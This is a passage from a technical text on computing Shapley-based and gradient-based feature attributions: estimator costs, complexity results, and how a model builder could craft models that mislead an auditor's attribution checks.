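The two-way guarantee doesn't fully hold for nuSHAP either. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which, as shown earlier, can make a feature count as relevant even if it never affects the output. If the sample contains only the two real records from the running example, the model $x_1$ gets scores of $(1/2, 1/2)$. If every value in the sample is unique, all the features get equal scores, as they did when conditional averages relied on exact matches. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user decide which values are close enough to match, but the scores then depend on that choice too.

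The tool also estimates the Shapley value from a random selection of feature orders. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that irrelevant features always get an estimate of zero, but relevant ones sometimes do too. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. For example, with 30 features, a relevant feature's exact score can be as low as $4 \times 10^{-10}$ if it makes a difference to only one coalition, and a random selection of orders will almost certainly miss that coalition.

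## Computing the scores without losing the guarantees

With 30 features, the Shapley value averages over $2^{30}$ coalitions, or about 1.07 billion. Few auditors can run a model that many times to explain one prediction, so most reported Shapley values are estimates. The exact scores satisfy the dummy axiom and completeness, but an estimate can violate either.

### The cost of 30 features

An auditor can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of feature orders, or switch to Integrated Gradients, which needs gradients at a few hundred points on a line. She could also use a formula that needs fewer coalitions. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a score, with the same name, that uses only $2d+2$ coalitions for $d$ features.

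| Method, for 30 features | One fixed baseline | 100 reference records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.07 billion model calls | 107 billion model calls |
| 100 sampled orders | 2,902 model calls | 290,101 model calls |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 300 gradients | 30,000 gradients |
| ESENSC | 62 model calls | 6,101 model calls |

At a million calls per second, the exact calculation takes 18 minutes with one baseline and 30 hours with 100 reference records. For a neural network, one gradient takes only a few times as much computation as one output, however many features there are.

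If the auditor pairs each sampled order with a single record instead of 100, she needs only 3,001 calls, and the estimates still average out to the marginal attribution.

The drawback of sampling is low precision. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees that a score is within $\varepsilon$ of its exact value with probability $1-\delta$ after

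$$m = \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

orders. With 100 orders and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error is 0.27. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 74,000 orders, or 2.1 million calls with one baseline. The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, and the auditor can estimate it from how much the scores vary between orders.

### Models with fast exact scores

For a decision tree, exact marginal attributions take little work. Take one reference record and one leaf of the tree. Let $A$ be the features on the path to the leaf whose actual values pass the path's tests but whose reference values fail, and let $B$ be those for which the reverse holds. If a feature fails with both values, the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, the tree reaches the leaf exactly when every feature in $A$ is known and every feature in $B$ is missing. If the leaf's output is $c$ and the sets have $a$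 and $b$ members, the leaf adds

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\;b!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{to each feature in } A, \qquad -c\,\frac{a!\;(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{to each feature in } B.$$

Summing over the leaves and averaging over the reference records gives the exact scores. With 100 reference records, this takes about a million tests for a tree with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 10. Because of linearity, the method also works for any model that adds up the outputs of many trees.

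Faster algorithms can lose accuracy. Linear TreeShap runs in time proportional to the number of leaves times the depth of the tree, but it solves a system of equations that magnifies rounding errors. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found that its numerical error could be $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm. If their algorithm is accurate to 16 decimal places, an error that large could turn a score of 0 into 0.1. Li and colleagues also use both algorithms with the path-dependent rule, whose scores change when a builder rewrites the tree.

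For other models, the exact calculation can be much harder. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could also decide whether any given logical formula has a solution, and most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. If the problem is #P-hard, the algorithm could also count such a formula's solutions.

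*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that if features are independent, computing all the Shapley scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Computing the average is no harder than computing the scores because, by completeness, the average equals the prediction minus the sum of the scores.

For the other direction, suppose that every feature is binary, that feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $p_j$, and that every feature of the explained input is 1. Let $V_k$ be the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions with $k$ features. Then for any $z > 0$,

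$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} z^k\,V_k = (1+z)^d\;\mathbb{E}_z[f(X)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average when feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$ instead. Computing this average for $d+1$ values of $z$ gives $d+1$ equations, which determine all the sums $V_k$. Doing this once with feature $i$ fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0 gives its score. Only $2(d+1)$ averages replace $2^d$ coalitions.

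The averages are easy to compute for linear models, decision trees and sums of trees. They are #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, and even for logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the features. This makes the earlier advice to explain probabilities harder to follow. The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear, so their exact scores can be computed without coalitions, but the sigmoid removes this shortcut for probabilities. Boosted trees have the same problem, because their summed output is usually a log-odds that a sigmoid then converts to a probability.

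Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, extend the tractable cases to logical circuits in which the inputs to each AND gate depend on different features and the inputs to each OR gate are never true together. If either condition is dropped, computing exact scores becomes #P-hard.

They also show that approximating the scores can be hard. Consider a classifier that accepts an applicant if at least one of several pairs of features is present. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate every score to within a small percentage. If the classifier can also require groups of more than two features, deciding which of two features has the higher score is intractable too. Sampling orders is consistent with these results because it controls the absolute error, not the percentage error. An auditor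 who samples can learn that a score is within 0.01 of zero, but may not learn whether it is exactly zero or which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

### Why proving that a feature is inert is hard

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare several value functions in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. They prove that fixed-baseline and marginal scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and sums of trees, even if the features follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state links each feature to the next. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) describes how researchers reached this result in stages, starting from independent features.

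When trees choose a class by majority vote, computing the scores is NP-hard even with a single fixed baseline. The proof turns any logical formula, with $m$ conditions on $d$ binary features, into such a model with one extra binary feature. For each condition, build a tree that votes 1 if the condition holds and the extra feature is 1. Then add $m-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2m-1$ trees votes 1 only if all $m$ conditions hold and the extra feature is 1.

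With a baseline of zeros and an explained input of ones, the extra feature's Shapley value is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. If there is no solution, the model always outputs 0 and the extra feature is globally inert. So no polynomial-time method can always tell whether a feature is globally inert in such models, unless P = NP. A builder could choose a solution first and then write a formula that it satisfies. She would know that the feature matters, but an auditor might never find an input that shows it.

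Marzouk and colleagues use weighted voting to show that computing fixed-baseline Shapley values for neural networks is intractable. Suppose three parties have 4, 4 and 1 votes. If a motion needs 8 votes, the small party never makes a difference, but if it needs 5, the small party can decide the result. Deciding whether a party ever matters is intractable when there are many parties, and a network can imitate the vote closely enough that we could use its Shapley values to tell.

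The same reasoning applies to corrected SHAP scores and to every other score that is zero exactly when a feature is logically irrelevant. Checking whether such a score is zero decides whether the feature is relevant. Computing the score is therefore at least as hard as deciding relevance, which is NP-hard for many models.

This can make a logical score harder to compute than an ordinary Shapley value for the same model. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, and it tests each feature at most once on any path. Arenas and colleagues' algorithm computes exact Shapley values for these diagrams in polynomial time if the features are independent, but Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for them.

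Necessity is easier to decide than relevance. A feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction. For a classifier whose output never falls when an input rises, two queries are enough to check this, one with the feature at its lowest value and one with it at its highest.

The runtimes that Huang and colleagues report for their scores based on blocked changes reflect the difference. For boosted trees on a vehicle dataset, these scores took hundreds of thousands of times as long to compute as SHAP. For single decision trees, their scores were faster than SHAP, but the comparison was unfair because they used the slower Kernel SHAP, as their tree-training software was incompatible with TreeSHAP.

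In databases, the logical approach can take less computation. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) scores each fact by the minimal sets of facts that support a query's answer. For common kinds of query, these sets are small enough to list, whereas the usual Shapley calculation is #P-hard. This advantage does not carry over to classifiers, which can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. Bienvenu and colleagues expect a version for classifiers to take more computation than SHAP.

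### The extra cost of conditional attribution

Exact conditional attributions are hard to compute even for the simplest models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns the value of one feature. The feature's marginal attribution is trivial to compute, but computing its conditional attribution is NP-hard if the feature influences all the others and they are otherwise independent, and #P-hard if the distribution is a table of records. The difficulty comes from the number of different coalitions whose known values carry information about the feature, so simplifying the model does not help.

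Sampling feature orders still works for conditional attribution, but each coalition needs its own draws for each applicant. Marginal attribution can use the same 100 reference records for every coalition and every applicant. With conditional attribution, 100 sampled orders of 30 features involve up to 2,900 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. At 100 draws each, a generative model has to produce up to 290,000 records to explain one applicant, or up to 290 million for 1,000 applicants.

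A surrogate model needs only one call per coalition, but the auditor has to train a new surrogate for every model a builder submits. She can reuse a generative model or a density model as long as the data stay the same, and Joint Baseline Shapley needs just one density value per coalition. Checking that the extra model is accurate takes additional work in each case.

### Estimates that keep the axioms

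Estimates from sampled orders satisfy the dummy axiom and completeness exactly if the auditor uses the same set of reference records for every coalition. In each order, the contribution $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is zero if the model ignores feature $i$, and the contributions of all the features add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ because the intermediate terms cancel. The average over any number of orders has the same two properties. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a nonzero estimate therefore proves that the model uses the feature, and the auditor doesn't need to allow for sampling error.

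This proof fails if the auditor draws new records for each term. For the model $x_1$ in the running example, $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\varnothing)$ both equal 1/2. If the auditor estimates each from 100 fresh records, the two estimates typically differ by about 0.07, and feature 2 gets a score of about 0.035, positive or negative, although it is globally inert.

Some programs sample separate orders for each feature. Inert features still score exactly zero if each comparison uses the same record on both sides, but the scores no longer add up exactly. In all of these schemes, symmetry holds only on average, because a small sample can place one feature late more often than another.

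Kernel SHAP works differently. It fits a linear model to the values of a sample of coalitions, choosing scores that minimize

$$\sum_{S} w_S\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing),$$

where the weights $w_S$ depend only on the size of the coalition. With all coalitions included, the solution is the exact Shapley value. With only some of them, the constraint still enforces completeness, but the dummy axiom can fail.

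Take the model $x_1x_2x_3$ with a fourth feature that it ignores, a baseline of zeros and an explained input of ones. The exact scores are $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0)$. If the sample contains every coalition of one feature and every coalition of three, Kernel SHAP returns

$$\left(\tfrac38,\ \tfrac38,\ \tfrac38,\ -\tfrac18\right).$$

The model's outputs are exact here, so more reference records would not help. The error comes from fitting a linear function to a three-way interaction without the coalitions of two features. A nonzero Kernel SHAP score for a feature therefore does not prove that the model uses that feature.

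An auditor who has to use Kernel SHAP can add a few artificial columns and delete them before calling the model. Any score these columns get is estimation error. If that error is as large as the disputed score, she needs more coalitions or a different estimator.

Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum over a finite number of points. An inert feature has a derivative of zero at every point, so it still scores zero, except for the problem with ReLU kinks described earlier. Completeness holds only approximately. For $x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, ten evenly spaced midpoints give $(0.3325, 0.6650)$ instead of $(1/3, 2/3)$, and the total is 0.9975 instead of 1.

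| Estimator | Inert features score exactly zero | Scores add up exactly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled orders, same reference records throughout | Yes | Yes |
| Separate sampled orders for each feature | Yes | No |
| New reference records for every term | No | No |
| Kernel SHAP with a sample of coalitions | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients with a finite number of steps | Yes, away from kinks | No |

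### What a completeness gap reveals

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output they should add up to. For Integrated Gradients, computing it takes only two extra model calls. A large gap can mean that there are too few steps, that the output jumps along the straight line from the baseline to the input, or that the scores and the predictions come from different outputs or baselines. The auditor should double the number of steps and see whether the gap shrinks. She should not spread the gap over the features to make the total match, because that gives credit to features that have no effect on the output.

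The test is useless for estimators that satisfy completeness by design. The Kernel SHAP scores above add up to exactly 1, although one of them is wrong by 1/8 and the others by 1/24 each. Scores computed from sampled orders also have no gap, even when only one order is sampled.

A small gap is not enough for Integrated Gradients either, because errors in different features can cancel. A builder who knows the number of steps can arrange this. Suppose the two features are always equal in the data, the auditor uses 300 midpoints from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the builder submits

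$$f = x_2 - (x_1 - x_2)\cos(600\pi x_1).$$

On real records the second term is zero, so the output is $x_2$. Along the line, the derivatives are $-\cos(600\pi t)$ and $1 + \cos(600\pi t)$, whose exact integrals are $(0,1)$. But at each of the 300 midpoints the cosine equals −1, so the computed scores are $(1,0)$. These scores give all the credit to the wrong feature, yet the completeness gap is zero.

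With 301 midpoints, the cosines cancel and the computed scores are correct. Repeating the calculation with a different number of steps, or with randomly shifted points, would therefore expose this trick, but it would not catch a builder who changes the exact integrals, as in the earlier ripple example.

### ESENSC: fewer coalitions, more blind spots

ESENSC gives exact, repeatable scores from very few coalitions. It starts by averaging what a feature adds when nothing else is known and what it adds when everything else is:

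$$b_j = \tfrac12\big[v(\{j\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})\big].$$

A feature is active if either bracket is nonzero. Inactive features score zero. The active features, which form the set $A$, share equally whatever is needed to satisfy completeness:

$$\psi_j = b_j + \frac{1}{|A|}\Big[v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in A} b_i\Big].$$

The formula is undefined if no feature is active. Dividing the remainder among all features, active or not, would give inert features credit. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with a fourth feature that the model ignores, this simpler rule gives $(3/8, 3/8, 3/8, -1/8)$, the same as Kernel SHAP, while ESENSC gives the correct $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0)$.

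Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms, for any number of features except three. Two of the axioms are completeness and the null player axiom, stated for $v$. The other three are:

- **Pairwise interaction splitting.** If no interaction involves more than two features, the scores equal the Shapley values.
- **Restricted differential marginality.** The difference between two active features' scores depends only on the differences between what they add to each coalition, as long as the set of active features stays the same.
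- **Information parsimony.** At most $2d+2$ coalitions can affect the scores.

The Shapley value satisfies the first four axioms. Those four require every coalition with 0, 1, $d-1$ or $d$ features to affect the scores. That uses up the whole allowance of $2d+2$ coalitions, so no others can affect the scores. With four or more features, a feature that makes no difference to the allowed coalitions gets the same score as if it never made a difference, and the null player axiom sets that score to zero. With three features, the allowance covers all eight coalitions, and the Shapley value satisfies all five axioms.

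In tests on housing and credit data, Hiraki and colleagues found that ESENSC stayed close to exact marginal attributions, with rank correlations near 1, and generally came closer than Kernel SHAP and another sampling method. They could check this only with up to 16 features, and in the housing data every feature beyond the first eight was random noise. The models came from ordinary training, so these results are weak evidence about models built to mislead.

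The model $6x_1x_2(1-x_3)$, with a baseline of zeros and an explained input of ones, shows the weakness. Feature 1 adds 6 to the coalition $\{2\}$ and nothing to any other. That coalition has a weight of 1/6 in the Shapley formula, so feature 1's Shapley value is 1, and the full Shapley attribution is $(1, 1, -2)$. ESENSC gives $(0,0,0)$. It uses the output for $\{1,2\}$ only when scoring feature 3.

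With more features, a builder can hide almost all of a model's behavior from ESENSC. For example, a model with 30 binary features could output $x_2$ if at most one or at least 29 of them equal 1, and $x_1$ otherwise. With a baseline of zeros and an explained input of ones again, ESENSC gives feature 2 all the credit and feature 1 none, but the Shapley values are 0.93 for feature 1 and 0.07 for feature 2. If the auditor had instead sampled two random orders, which takes about as many model evaluations as ESENSC, feature 1 would have received a nonzero score with a probability of 99.5%.

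ESENSC can also give substantial scores to features that hardly matter. If the builder adds $10^{-9}x_4$ to the model $x_1x_2x_3$, feature 4 becomes active and receives a quarter of the remainder. Its score falls from 0 to about −1/8, although its Shapley value is only $10^{-9}$. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because the model uses feature 4.

Linearity fails for a similar reason. ESENSC gives $(0,0,0)$ for $6x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ and $(1,0,0)$ for $x_1$, but $(2.5,\ 0,\ -1.5)$ for their sum, because adding $x_1$ changes which features are active. A nonzero ESENSC score proves that the model uses a feature, but an auditor should not draw conclusions from a zero or the size of a score without checking other coalitions.

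### A certificate for changed inputs

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, offer a guarantee against an attacker, but a different attacker from the builder. Their method applies to random-subspace ensembles, which run a base model on many random subsets of $k$ of the $d$ features and take a majority vote. If $Z$ is a random subset, $h$ is the base model and $\hat y$ is the winning class, feature $i$ scores

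$$\alpha_i = \frac1k\,P\big(i \in Z \text{ and } h(Z) = \hat y\big) = \frac1d\,P\big(h(Z) = \hat y \,\big|\, i \in Z\big).$$

The ensemble has already computed these votes, so the scores take almost no extra computation. They add up to the winning class's share of the vote, satisfy symmetry, and rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values of that share. Wang and Jia give up linearity and the dummy axiom. For example, if a base model predicts the same class for every subset of ten features, each feature scores 1/10, even though none affects the prediction.

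If an attacker changes the ensemble's prediction by changing up to $T$ features of an input, such as words in a message, the certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of the changed features will be among the $e$ highest-scoring ones. This works because the attacker can only change votes from subsets that contain a changed feature, and winning enough of those votes for the new class tends to raise the changed features' scores for that class. The guaranteed number depends on the original vote and is a smaller share of the changes when the attacker can change more features. Because the ensemble estimates its votes by sampling, Wang and Jia's certificates hold with 99% confidence by default.

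The proof assumes that the base model stays the same and only the input changes, so it gives no protection against a builder who designs the base model. An auditor could put the builder's model inside her own random-subspace ensemble, but the scores would then explain the ensemble rather than the builder's model. In their text experiments, Wang and Jia drop 80% of the words by default. Dropping 80% of the features in a loan application with 30 would leave the builder's model with six, and its predictions might bear little relation to the ones applicants receive.
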